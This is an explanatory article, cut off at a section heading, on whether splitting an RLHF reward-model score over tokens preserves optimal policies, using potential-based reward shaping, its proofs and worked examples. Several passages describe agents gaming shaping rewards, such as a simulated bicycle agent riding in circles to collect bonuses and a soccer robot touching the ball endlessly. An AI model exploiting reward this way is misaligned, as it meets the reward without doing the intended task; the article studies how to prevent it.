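# Potential-based reward shaping as a guarantee for reward-model scores split over tokens

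## What does it mean to split one reward-model score over tokens?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of their answers. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. In the usual form of RLHF, a second model, called the reward model, gives each finished answer a single score, and training makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores. Since about 2024, researchers have proposed spreading that score over the answer's tokens, so that training has a signal at every token and not just at the last one. Many of them argue that this leaves the best possible behaviour unchanged, citing a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Whether the theorem covers their methods depends on details that are easy to miss, starting with what the score measures.

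### The reward model, the policy and the reference model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically between two answers to the same prompt, and train a *reward model* to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, they run reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores.

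The reward model is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into one number. Developers fit it so that the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An answer that scores 0.2 higher than another has a 55% chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores 1.0 higher has a 73% chance. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change the probability, as Lambert points out. A score of 1.2 therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

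The language model under training is the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next action in every situation. It starts out competent, and developers do not want reinforcement learning to spoil it or to exploit errors in the reward model. So they keep a fixed model for comparison, the *reference model*, which is often a copy of the policy from before this stage, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the form that Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, write out, each token costs

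β · log( π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far) )

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and the coefficient β sets how steep the charge is. Suppose the policy gives a token probability 0.9 where the reference model gives it 0.6, and β is 0.1. The charge is then 0.1 × log 1.5, or about 0.04. A token that the policy has made less likely earns a small refund instead, though the average charge over the policy's own choices can never fall below zero. The per-token divergences also add up, in expectation, to the divergence between the two models over whole responses, an identity that *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) gives explicitly. Not everyone uses the penalty. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), some recent work leaves it out.

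### Text generation as a sequence of choices

Reinforcement learning can treat a whole response as a single action with a single reward, or it can treat each token as a separate action. Splitting a score over tokens only makes sense on the token view, since a single action has no parts to share the score. Developers mix the two views in practice by learning the reward for whole responses and then optimising token by token, which *From r to Q* (2024) calls a contradiction.

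The standard formal version of the token view is the *token-level decision process*, which Han and Hu (2026) describe in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old state with that token appended, so the transitions are *deterministic*, and the only randomness is in the policy's choice of token. A special end token finishes the response and leads to a state where nothing further happens and no further reward arrives. In practice, a length cap ensures that every response finishes.

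The state includes the whole text so far, not just the latest token, because a single word such as "brown" carries too little of the history, as Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the theory of decision processes, a state must hold everything relevant to what comes next, and here both the next token and the final score can depend on any earlier word.

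The possible states therefore form a tree, which matters a good deal for the theorem. Two responses share states until their tokens first differ, and they share none after that. Each state has exactly one history, so any number computed from the text so far is a function of the current state. In most decision problems, different histories can lead to the same state, as when different chess games reach the same position.

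### Return, discount factor and optimal policy

Number the tokens of a response from 0, so that a response of n tokens occupies positions 0 to n − 1, and write rₜ for the reward at position t. The *return* is the sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When γ = 1, rewards are not discounted and the return is their sum. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats discounting as optional for tasks that end. It also treats γ as part of the objective, so changing γ changes what training optimizes.

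Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF implementations set the discount factor γ to 1. The score belongs to the whole response, and there is no principled reason to weight its tokens differently by position. Two papers on token rewards, *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), define γ as strictly less than 1 but then compute returns without discounting.

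A policy's *expected return* is its average return over the responses it writes. An *optimal policy* is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy for a given prompt puts all its probability on the response with the highest return (or shares it among several if they tie), because an average cannot be larger than its largest member. Finding the best policy is then the same problem as finding the best response. With the penalty, the two problems differ, because a policy is penalized for putting all its probability on one response.

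The usual arrangement in RLHF is the *sparse reward*. For a prompt x and a finished response y with score R(x, y),

rₜ = 0 for t < n − 1, and rₙ₋₁ = R(x, y)

The whole score R(x, y) is given at the end token, so the return is γⁿ⁻¹R(x, y), which equals the score when γ = 1. A *split*, or redistributed reward, instead assigns parts of the score to individual tokens. The simplest is the *even split*, which gives every token the same share, rₜ = R(x, y)/n.

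### Why split the score at all?

The complaint about sparse rewards is that one number has to account for a very large number of choices. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem, puts the responses of early RLHF at around 500 tokens. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, the average on a 2025 mathematics competition was about 23,000. Scoring each reasoning step separately helps only partly. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* that a single step can still run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. Working out which choices deserve credit for an outcome is called the *credit assignment* problem, and it remains an active area of research. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, though many of them concern agents that use tools rather than single responses.

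Li and colleagues illustrate the complaint with the question "Was Walt Disney the original creator of Mickey Mouse?" The response begins with "Yes", restates the claim, and scores 0.8. "Yes" does most to determine the score, but its own reward is zero and the end token receives the full 0.8. The example slightly overstates the problem, because a reinforcement learning algorithm credits each token with the rewards that come after it as well as its own, so "Yes" is still credited with the 0.8. But so is every other token in the response, and only a comparison across many samples can show which word mattered.

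Some experimental evidence suggests that a sparse reward slows or destabilises training. Chan and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews in length bands ranging from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. With the sparse reward, training became less stable as the reviews got longer. More runs failed, though those that succeeded did about as well as the runs on short reviews. The even split stayed stable at every length, even though it contains no information about which tokens mattered.

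The even split did not always help. On the film reviews without the length bands, its average reward during training was 6.60, against 7.21 for the sparse reward. The two tied at 9.03 on summaries of Reddit posts, and the even split scored higher on single-turn dialogue, at 6.44 against 5.78. Chan and colleagues say they did not search extensively over training settings, so better settings might have prevented some of the failed sparse runs.

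Besides affecting how easily a policy learns, new rewards may change *what* it learns. Chan and colleagues raise this concern before offering a proof against it. Training increases the return from whatever rewards it is given. If the token rewards add up to a higher total for a different response than the one the original score favours, a perfectly successful training run will end at the wrong response.

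### A running example

An example with three short replies shows how this could happen. Suppose a prompt asks a yes-or-no question and the policy can only answer "Yes, end", "Yes, indeed, end" or "No, end", where "end" is the end token. The table lists rewards in order of position, with the first token at position 0.

| Reply | Tokens | Score | Sparse reward | Even split | Undiscounted total of the even split |
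|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, end | 2 | 1.0 | 0, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Yes, indeed, end | 3 | 1.2 | 0, 0, 1.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 |
| No, end | 2 | 0.2 | 0, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |

The policy faces two real decisions: whether to open with "Yes" or "No", and, after "Yes", whether to stop or add "indeed". Let p be the probability of "Yes" and q the probability of "indeed" once "Yes" is there. With the sparse reward, no discounting and no KL penalty, the expected return is

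p(1 − q) × 1.0 + pq × 1.2 + (1 − p) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8p + 0.2pq

A policy with p = q = 1/2 gets 0.65 on average. The maximum is 1.2, at p = q = 1, so the optimal policy always writes "Yes, indeed, end".

Running a reward model on an unfinished reply gives that fragment's *prefix score*. In the example, the prefix scores are 0.5 for the prompt alone, 0.8 after "Yes", 0.9 after "Yes, indeed" and 0.1 after "No". Prefix scores need not be good forecasts of the final score, because developers ordinarily train the reward model on comparisons of complete responses. After "No", only the end token can follow, so the final score is certain to be 0.2, but the prefix score is 0.1. The prefix score after "Yes, indeed" is 0.9, although the final score is certain to be 1.2.

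The even split gives undiscounted totals of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2, and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, the same as the original scores. Since each reply keeps its return, each policy keeps its expected return, the formula in p and q still holds, and "Yes, indeed, end" is still best. However, the opening "Yes" earns 0.5 if the reply stops there and 0.4 if it goes on, although the state and the token are identical in the two cases. We therefore cannot calculate the reward for "Yes" when the policy writes it. This does not change the totals, but a standard decision process does not allow a reward to depend on later tokens.

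Averaging the token rewards instead of adding them can change which reply is best. Suppose a programmer computes the even split correctly but then averages each reply's token rewards. The returns become 0.5 for "Yes, end", 0.4 for "Yes, indeed, end" and 0.1 for "No, end". "Yes, end" now has the highest return, so a policy that learns this reward perfectly will never write "Yes, indeed, end", the reply with the highest score.

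A split can keep the same reply best without matching the original totals exactly. Subtracting the prompt's own prefix score of 0.5 from every total gives returns of 0.5, 0.7 and −0.3. None of these equals the original score, but "Yes, indeed, end" still comes first. Other changes to the total can change which reply is best, and a discount factor or a KL penalty may affect which changes are harmless. We therefore need to know which splits keep the best policy the best.

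## What did Ng, Harada and Russell prove?

Designers of learning systems faced this problem long before anyone trained language models on human preferences. If a task's only reward comes at the end, a learner may act mostly at random for a long time before it earns anything. So designers add small rewards for steps in the right direction, a practice called *reward shaping* after a method of animal training. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. A trainer can keep changing the rewards as the dog improves, but this is less practical with an algorithm, which may find a way to earn the small rewards without doing the task.

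### Bonuses that an agent can collect for ever

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because part of every lap earned a reward for heading towards the goal and the rest carried no penalty. Parr describes a similar failure in robot soccer, where a robot rewarded for getting the ball touches it over and over and never tries to score.

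*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives a small numerical version of the bicycle problem. There are four positions in a row, with the goal after the fourth. Each step left or right gives a reward of −1, except the final step into the goal, which gives 100. There is no discounting, so an agent that starts at the first position and goes straight to the goal gets a total reward of −3 + 100 = 97.

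If every step to the right also earns a bonus of 3, going straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But a step right followed by a step left earns 2 − 1 = 1 and puts the agent back where it was. If the agent makes that detour a thousand times before going to the goal, it earns 1,106. No route is best any longer, because adding another detour always increases the total.

Discounting limits the value of the detours, which can hide the fault without removing it. At γ = 0.99, stepping back and forth forever is worth about 51, and going straight to the goal is worth about 103. At γ = 0.999, stepping back and forth is worth about 501 and going straight to the goal about 106, so the agent never reaches the goal.

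Subtracting 3 from the reward for every step to the left fixes the problem. The detour then lowers the agent's total reward by 2, as it did without the bonuses. Parr's general condition for the undiscounted case is that the bonuses around any cycle must add up to zero. An easy way to meet it is to assign each position a number and, whenever the agent moves, add the new position's number minus the old one's to the reward. Klassen uses 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal. An agent that returns to a position returns to the same number, so its bonuses along the way add up to zero. Every route from the first position to the goal earns a total bonus of exactly 9.

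Potentials behave like heights on a hill, where the net climb between two points is the same by every path. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes the comparison exact with a version of vector calculus in which the bonus is the gradient of a potential, as in the physics of conservative forces.

### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this kind of bonus is safe in general and, in a certain sense, the only kind that is. Their setting is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a discount factor γ, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for going from state s to state s′ by action a. The token-level decision process is a special case in which the current state and action determine the next state.

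A designer adds a shaping term F, so that the new reward is R′ = R + F, and changes nothing else. The term is *potential-based* if some function Φ, the *potential*, gives each state a number such that

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every transition. When γ = 1, the definition leaves out transitions that start in the absorbing state, a state that the agent cannot leave and where it earns nothing more.

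The theorem needs further conditions only when γ = 1, because returns could then be infinite. Ng and colleagues impose two, which Klassen lists. The process must have an absorbing state, and every policy must reach that state with probability 1 from any starting state. The row of four positions breaks the second condition, because an agent can step back and forth there forever. Text generation meets both conditions because of the end token and the length cap.

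The theorem's first part, *sufficiency*, is that if F is potential-based, then R + F and R have exactly the same optimal policies, for every reward R and all transition probabilities. The course notes *Inverse RL* state the second part, *necessity*, as follows: if F is not potential-based, there exist transition probabilities and a reward R for which no optimal policy under R + F is optimal under R. Much of the confusion about the theorem comes from reading "there exist" as "for all".

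### First proof: the sum telescopes

The shorter proof of sufficiency adds up what the shaping term contributes to one run of the process. Suppose the run passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. After discounting, the shaping term at position t contributes

γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ)

Add these from t = 0 to T − 1. The positive part at each position cancels the negative part at the next one, and only the two ends of the sum survive:

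γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The cancellation depends on the γ in front of Φ(s′). Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave it out, and then the terms cancel only if γ = 1.

If γ is below 1 and the process goes on for ever, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, because a potential on finitely many states is bounded. If γ = 1, every run ends in the absorbing state, so Φ(s_T) is the same number for all of them. (A run that stops after finitely many steps with γ below 1 needs more care. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, deal with it by requiring the potential to be zero at terminal states.)

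That leaves −Φ(s₀), possibly plus a constant. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount. A policy that was best before is still best. The rest of the ranking also stays the same, which is more than the theorem states.

The three-reply example shows the cancellation. It uses the sparse reward with γ = 1 and takes the prefix scores as the potential, which is 0.5 for the prompt, 0.8 after "Yes", 0.9 after "Yes, indeed", 0.1 after "No", and 0 once the reply has ended.

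| Reply | Sparse reward | Shaping term | New reward | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, end | 0, 1.0 | 0.3, −0.8 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Yes, indeed, end | 0, 0, 1.2 | 0.3, 0.1, −0.9 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.7 |
| No, end | 0, 0.2 | −0.4, −0.1 | −0.4, 0.1 | −0.3 |

The shaping terms add up to −0.5 in every row, which is the negative of the prompt's potential. Some of these prefix scores are poor forecasts, but that doesn't matter because the potential can be any function of the state.

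### Second proof: every action value in a state shifts equally

Klassen presents a proof that works one decision at a time. Let Q*(s, a) be the *optimal action value*, the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q* in each state. These values satisfy the *Bellman equation*, in which E is the average over possible next states:

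Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

The maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and take it away again inside the maximum, which is legitimate because Φ(s′) is the same for every a′:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The first three terms on the right are now the shaped reward R′. Writing Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), the equation becomes

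Q̂(s, a) = E[ R′(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped problem. Under the theorem's conditions it has only one solution, so Q̂ is the optimal action value under the shaped reward. When γ = 1, the absorbing state needs separate treatment, and the formula holds as written if Φ is zero there.

Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action with the highest value stays highest. In the example, after "Yes", the value of stopping falls from 1.0 to 0.2 and the value of adding "indeed" falls from 1.2 to 0.4. Both fall by 0.8, so the value of adding "indeed" is still higher by 0.2.

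The shaping term does vary with the action, through the state that the action leads to. At the prompt, "Yes" earns 0.3 and "No" earns −0.4, but later shaping rewards cancel this difference exactly. "Yes" leads to a state with a potential of 0.8, so the shaping rewards over the rest of the reply add up to −0.8. After "No", the potential is 0.1 and they add up to −0.1, so the total is −0.5 in both cases.

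The same shift applies to the action values of any policy, optimal or not. Shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies too, as Klassen points out. In the example, the policy that makes both choices by coin flip earns 0.65 without shaping, against a best possible 1.2. With shaping it earns 0.15 against 0.7, so it falls short by 0.55 in both cases. Skalse and colleagues add that shaping doesn't change the *advantage*, which is an action's value minus the average value of the policy's choices in that state.

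### What the necessity half rules out

Jenner and colleagues prove a version of necessity whose main idea fits in a paragraph. Suppose a term F leaves the optimal policies alone whatever the reward R is. Then it must do so when R is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under a zero reward, so every policy must also be optimal under F alone, which means that all policies collect the same expected total of F. If two routes out of some state collected different totals, one could choose transitions that let the agent pick between them, and the poorer route would not be optimal. So the total of F from a state s onwards is a single number, C(s), for every route. Following one step of a route gives

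C(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γC(s′)

and setting Φ = −C turns this into F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The term was potential-based all along.

A shaping term F that is not potential-based therefore adds up to different totals along two routes from the same state. An adversary can choose a true reward R that gives the route with the smaller total half the difference and gives the other route nothing. The route with the smaller total is then best under R, but the other is best under R + F.

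The adversary has to be free to choose, though. Suppose someone adds a bonus of 0.1 for the word "indeed" in the three-reply example. The bonus is not potential-based, because it raises the total of only one reply. But the totals become 1.0, 1.3 and 0.2, so "Yes, indeed, end" is still the best reply, by a wider margin than before. If the reward model had scored that reply at 0.95 instead of 1.2, the best reply would have been "Yes, end" at 1.0, and the bonus would have pushed the longer reply past it to 1.05. Without knowing the scores, a designer can't check whether the bonus changes the best reply, and so can't rely on it.

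Ng and colleagues state this limit in their abstract, where they write that other transformations may give suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). Text generation allows a large further assumption, because its transitions are known exactly. The 1999 result, as Jenner and colleagues describe it, supposes that nothing is known about the transitions, so any state might follow any other. For example, a term that adds 5 to the reward for going from "No" to "Yes, indeed" in one step need not be potential-based. It would be unsafe under the original theorem, but no model can take that step. Proving that a token reward breaks the 1999 condition therefore doesn't prove that it can change the best response.

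Knowing the transitions helps less than one might hope. Jenner and colleagues show that potential-based terms are still the only safe ones under many restrictions on the transitions, provided that wherever two next states are possible, different actions can lead to them. Text meets this condition because each token leads to its own next state. Their proof also assumes discounting and a process that never stops. A finished response can meet the second assumption by staying in its final state forever. The same result holds for text without discounting, because if a term adds more to one response than to another, the two can have scores close enough for the term to reverse their order.

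So if the shaping term must be safe for every possible reward, knowing the transitions only allows it to depart from the potential-based form on impossible steps. Any other departure requires knowing something about the scores themselves.

### The 1999 experiments

The theorem holds for any potential, but the formula for the shifted values suggests a useful one. If Φ(s) equals the best return obtainable from s, known as the *optimal value* V*(s), then every state has a value of zero under the shaped reward. The best action in each state also has a value of zero and every other action has a negative value, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead. V* isn't known at the start, since computing it amounts to solving the problem, but a rough estimate may still help.

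Ng and colleagues tested this on two small simulated tasks, which Klassen describes. In one, an agent crosses a square grid from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner. It tries to move north, south, east or west and succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise it moves in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of -1, with no discounting. Since each attempt to move closer to the goal gains about 0.8 squares on average, they estimated V* as minus the number of squares left, divided by 0.8. They compared learning with this estimate as the potential, with half of it, and with no shaping.

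The estimate is a good one because it lets the agent tell a good move from a bad one after a few tries, before it has ever reached the goal. Moving one square closer raises the potential by 1.25. Away from the edges, an attempt to move closer earns −1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 0 on average, and an attempt to move away earns −2.

In the other task, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the state recorded which flags it had collected. Ng, Harada and Russell estimated the total time t needed to finish and assumed that the five stages took about equally long. With n stages complete, the potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, so each flag raised it by a fifth of t. They also tried a more finely tuned estimate. They conclude in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time.

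In both tasks, Ng, Harada and Russell could estimate the remaining distance reasonably well from the map, so the experiments tested potentials that were already fairly accurate. Parr warns that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, even though it doesn't change the optimal policy. Potentials are very closely related to value estimates. Wiewiora (2011) proved that certain learning algorithms make the same updates whether they receive the shaping rewards or start with the potential built into their initial value estimates.

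Later work extended the theorem to potentials that also depend on the action or the time step. Jenner and colleagues derive both extensions from their calculus. Letting the potential depend on the time step adds nothing for text, because the state already determines how many tokens the model has written.

### Which other reward changes keep the optimal policies?

Ng and colleagues also allow a change that involves no potential, the "positive linear transformation familiar from utility theory". Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *Inverse RL* mistakenly lists this as a special case of potential-based shaping. It isn't one, because doubling a reward R means adding R to itself, and R is not usually a difference of potentials.

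Utility theory also allows adding a constant. Adding the same constant to every response's total reward leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, but adding it to every *token's* reward can change the ranking, because longer responses receive it more times. In the three-reply example, subtracting 0.3 from each token's reward lowers "Yes, end" from 1.0 to 0.4 and "Yes, indeed, end" from 1.2 to 0.3, which makes the shorter reply the best.

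For a fixed decision process, Skalse and colleagues worked out the complete set of reward changes that keep the optimal policies. They assume finitely many states and actions and a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one exactly when some function Ψ gives each state a number such that, for every state and action,

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

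with equality for the actions that were optimal under the old reward and for no others. Ψ plays the part of the new optimal value function. One may pick any numbers for it, then set the rewards so that the old best actions just achieve those values and all other actions fall short by any amount at all. Potential-based shaping is the case Ψ = V* − Φ, in which each inferior action falls short by exactly as much as it did before.

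The wider set includes some very coarse rewards. In the three-reply example, suppose "No" as the first token and the end token straight after "Yes" each get a reward of −1, and every other token gets 0. The best reply is still "Yes, indeed, end", with a total of 0. "Yes, end" and "No, end" both total −1, although the reward model scored them 1.0 and 0.2.

Nobody could have designed the blunt reward without already knowing the best reply, and its penalties would be wrong for almost any other set of scores. The condition refers to the old optimal actions, so checking it means solving the original problem first. Potential-based shaping needs no such knowledge, so it is useful to a designer who is still looking for the solution.

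A stricter standard is to keep the ranking of all policies, including the bad ones. Skalse and colleagues suggest this may be more prudent, since practical algorithms often fail to find the best policy. Skalse and Abate (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) prove that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and *S′-redistribution*. S′-redistribution moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward, and it also allows any change to the reward for impossible transitions. In text, each token leads to only one possible next state, so only shaping and positive scaling can change the reward on steps that a model can actually take.

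For undiscounted responses to a single prompt, we can test this using only the totals. A policy can produce any mixture of responses, so ranking policies means ranking mixtures. A standard result in utility theory is that two sets of totals rank mixtures in the same order if and only if each new total equals the old one times a fixed positive number, plus a fixed constant. The shaped totals pass because they are the old scores minus 0.5. The blunt reward fails because it gives "Yes, end" and "No, end" the same total.

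## When is a split of the score the same thing as potential-based shaping?

The 1999 theorem concerns a term added to a reward, but a split replaces the reward altogether. Subtracting one reward from the other makes the two cases comparable. Write rₜ for the sparse reward at position t and r̃ₜ for the reward that the split pays there. Switching to the split then has the same effect as adding

Fₜ = r̃ₜ − rₜ

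to the sparse reward, and the theorem applies if F is a difference of potentials. With no discounting, the usual setting in RLHF and the simplest place to start, that means Fₜ = Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) at every token.

### Every prefix-only split has a potential

Call a split *prefix-only* if each token's reward depends only on the prompt, the earlier tokens and the token itself. Such a split always has a potential, and finding it takes one line. Set Φ to 0 at the prompt, and at every later state let it be the sum of the differences so far:

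Φ(sₜ) = F₀ + F₁ + … + Fₜ₋₁

The next token adds Fₜ to the sum, so Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) = Fₜ, as required. The sparse reward is zero before the end token, so until then Φ is the total reward the split has assigned to the tokens so far.

A potential has to be a function of the state. In most decision problems a running sum isn't a function of the state, because different paths to the same state can give different sums. A text state has only one history and therefore only one running sum. The split also has to be prefix-only, because otherwise the sum at a given state would depend on tokens the model hasn't written yet.

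This argument must be missing something, however, because it doesn't use the score and so applies equally well to the 0.1 bonus for the word "indeed", which can change the best reply. The bonus's running sum is 0 until the word appears and 0.1 from then on, including after the reply has finished.

In the token-level decision process of Han and Hu, the end token leads to an absorbing state. A potential assigns one number to each state, so if all replies end in the same absorbing state, Φ can't be 0.1 there for one reply and 0 for the others, and the bonus isn't potential-based. A modeller could instead give each finished reply its own absorbing state. The bonus would then have the right form, but the theorem's proof would no longer work, because it requires the last potential to be the same for every run.

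### The condition is on the totals

Adding up F over a whole response gives the split's total minus the score. By telescoping, it also gives the final potential minus the prompt's potential. So for a prefix-only split without discounting, the theorem applies exactly when each prompt x has a constant c(x) such that every complete response y satisfies

r̃₀ + r̃₁ + … + r̃ₙ₋₁ = R(x, y) + c(x)

If the split is potential-based and all responses share a final potential, the telescoped sum has the same first and last potentials for every response to x, and their difference is c(x). Conversely, if the totals satisfy the equation, the running sum ends at c(x) for every response to x. Subtracting c(x) from the potentials of the prompt and every later state leaves their differences unchanged and makes the final potential zero. The constant can vary between prompts because the policy doesn't affect which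 prompt it is given.

A designer can therefore choose any rewards for the tokens before the end, provided that they are prefix-only and the end token gets the rest of the score. In the three-reply example, the bonus for "indeed" becomes harmless if the end token of that reply gets 1.1 instead of 1.2. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) applies the same repair to agents that receive bonuses for exploring, subtracting all the bonuses at the last step of the episode.

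Adding c(x) to the totals of two answers also leaves the predicted human preference between them unchanged. *From r to Q* therefore groups token rewards that differ by potential-based shaping into one class, whose members all predict the same preferences. Its theorem includes the same condition on the final state, requiring every terminal state to have a value of zero.

### The prefix-score difference

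Li and colleagues split the score by running the reward model on every prefix of the response. Each token's reward is the score of the prefix that ends with that token minus the score of the prefix just before it. For the end token, the reward is the final score of the whole response minus the score of the prefix just before the end token.

| Reply | Reward model's outputs, from the prompt onwards | Token rewards | Total | Total minus score |
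|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, end | 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Yes, indeed, end | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| No, end | 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 | −0.4, 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The last column is the same in every row, so the split meets the condition with c(x) = −0.5. The split meets the condition for any reward model, because the intermediate outputs cancel and only the prompt's prefix score is missing from the total.

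The running-sum potential is 0 at the prompt, 0.3 after "Yes", 0.4 after "Yes, indeed", −0.4 after "No" and −0.5 after every end token. Adding 0.5 to each value gives the prefix scores for unfinished replies and 0 for finished ones. This is the potential from the earlier demonstration of telescoping, and the token rewards also match.

The last step is easy to get wrong, because the potential is the reward model's output on unfinished text but zero on finished text. At the end of "Yes, end", the sparse reward is 1.0 and the shaping term is 0 − 0.8, which gives the 0.2 in the table. If the potential were the reward model's output on finished text too, the shaping term would be 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the end token would earn 1.2. The reply's total would then be 1.5, which is twice its score minus 0.5. Doubling every score doesn't change which reply is best here, but the token rewards would no longer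 add up to the original score minus 0.5, so they wouldn't be a split of it.

Li and colleagues also allow a mixture that gives weight w to the token rewards and 1 − w to the sparse reward. Each response's total is the score minus w times the prompt's prefix score, so the mixture is also potential-based, with w times the prefix score as its potential. At w = 0.5, "Yes, indeed, end" earns 0.15, 0.05 and 0.75, a total of 0.95. They used w = 1 in most of their experiments and w = 0.5 for summarisation with their newer base model.

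They describe their token rewards as non-Markovian, meaning dependent on more than the current state and action, because each reward compares the current prefix with the previous one. In text, however, the current prefix contains the previous one, so the difference between their scores is an ordinary function of state and action, and the 1999 theorem applies directly.

### Splits that use later tokens

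In the even split, however, the reward for "Yes" depends on whether "indeed" follows. This makes it a *hindsight split*, one in which a token's reward also depends on later tokens. Its running sum after "Yes" could be either 0.5 or 0.4, so no function of the text so far can serve as the potential.

Averaging the reward over the possible continuations doesn't make the theorem apply. If the policy adds "indeed" with probability q, the average reward for "Yes" is 0.5 − 0.1q. This average changes as the policy learns, but the theorem only covers comparisons between policies under one fixed reward function.

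Yet the even split's totals are exactly the original scores, so we would expect the best policy to stay the same. A different theorem covers this case, from *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which introduces a method for problems where rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. The paper tests the method on small artificial tasks and Atari games.

### Return equivalence

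Arjona-Medina and colleagues work with a *sequence-Markov decision process*, in which the reward may depend on anything in the sequence. The next state still depends only on the current state and action, and the policy depends only on the current state. Two such processes are *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are *strictly* return-equivalent if every complete sequence of states and actions also has the same expected return in both. If the reward model gives each response a fixed score and the split involves no randomness, strict return-equivalence means that the rewards for each response add up to the same total in both processes.

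A *reward redistribution*, in their terminology, is a fixed procedure that spreads each sequence's return along the sequence and preserves its total. Their theorem states that redistribution leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The proof is short enough to write in one line. Let π(y | x) be the probability that policy π writes response y to prompt x, and let G(x, y) be the response's total reward. Then

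expected return of π = Σ π(y | x) · G(x, y), summed over all responses y

If a split leaves every G(x, y) unchanged, it also leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, so the same policies still have the highest expected return. The proof holds regardless of when the rewards arrive or which tokens they depend on, and it requires neither a potential nor a Bellman equation.

The conclusion doesn't require exactly equal totals. The prefix-score difference isn't strictly return-equivalent to the sparse reward, but its constant c(x) shifts every policy's expected return equally. Arjona-Medina and colleagues remark that their definition also extends to cases where the new expected return is a strictly monotonic function of the old one. For text, this extension allows only positive scaling and an added constant, because a policy's expected return is an average over responses and the ranking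 of mixtures must be preserved.

### RUDDER's best redistribution

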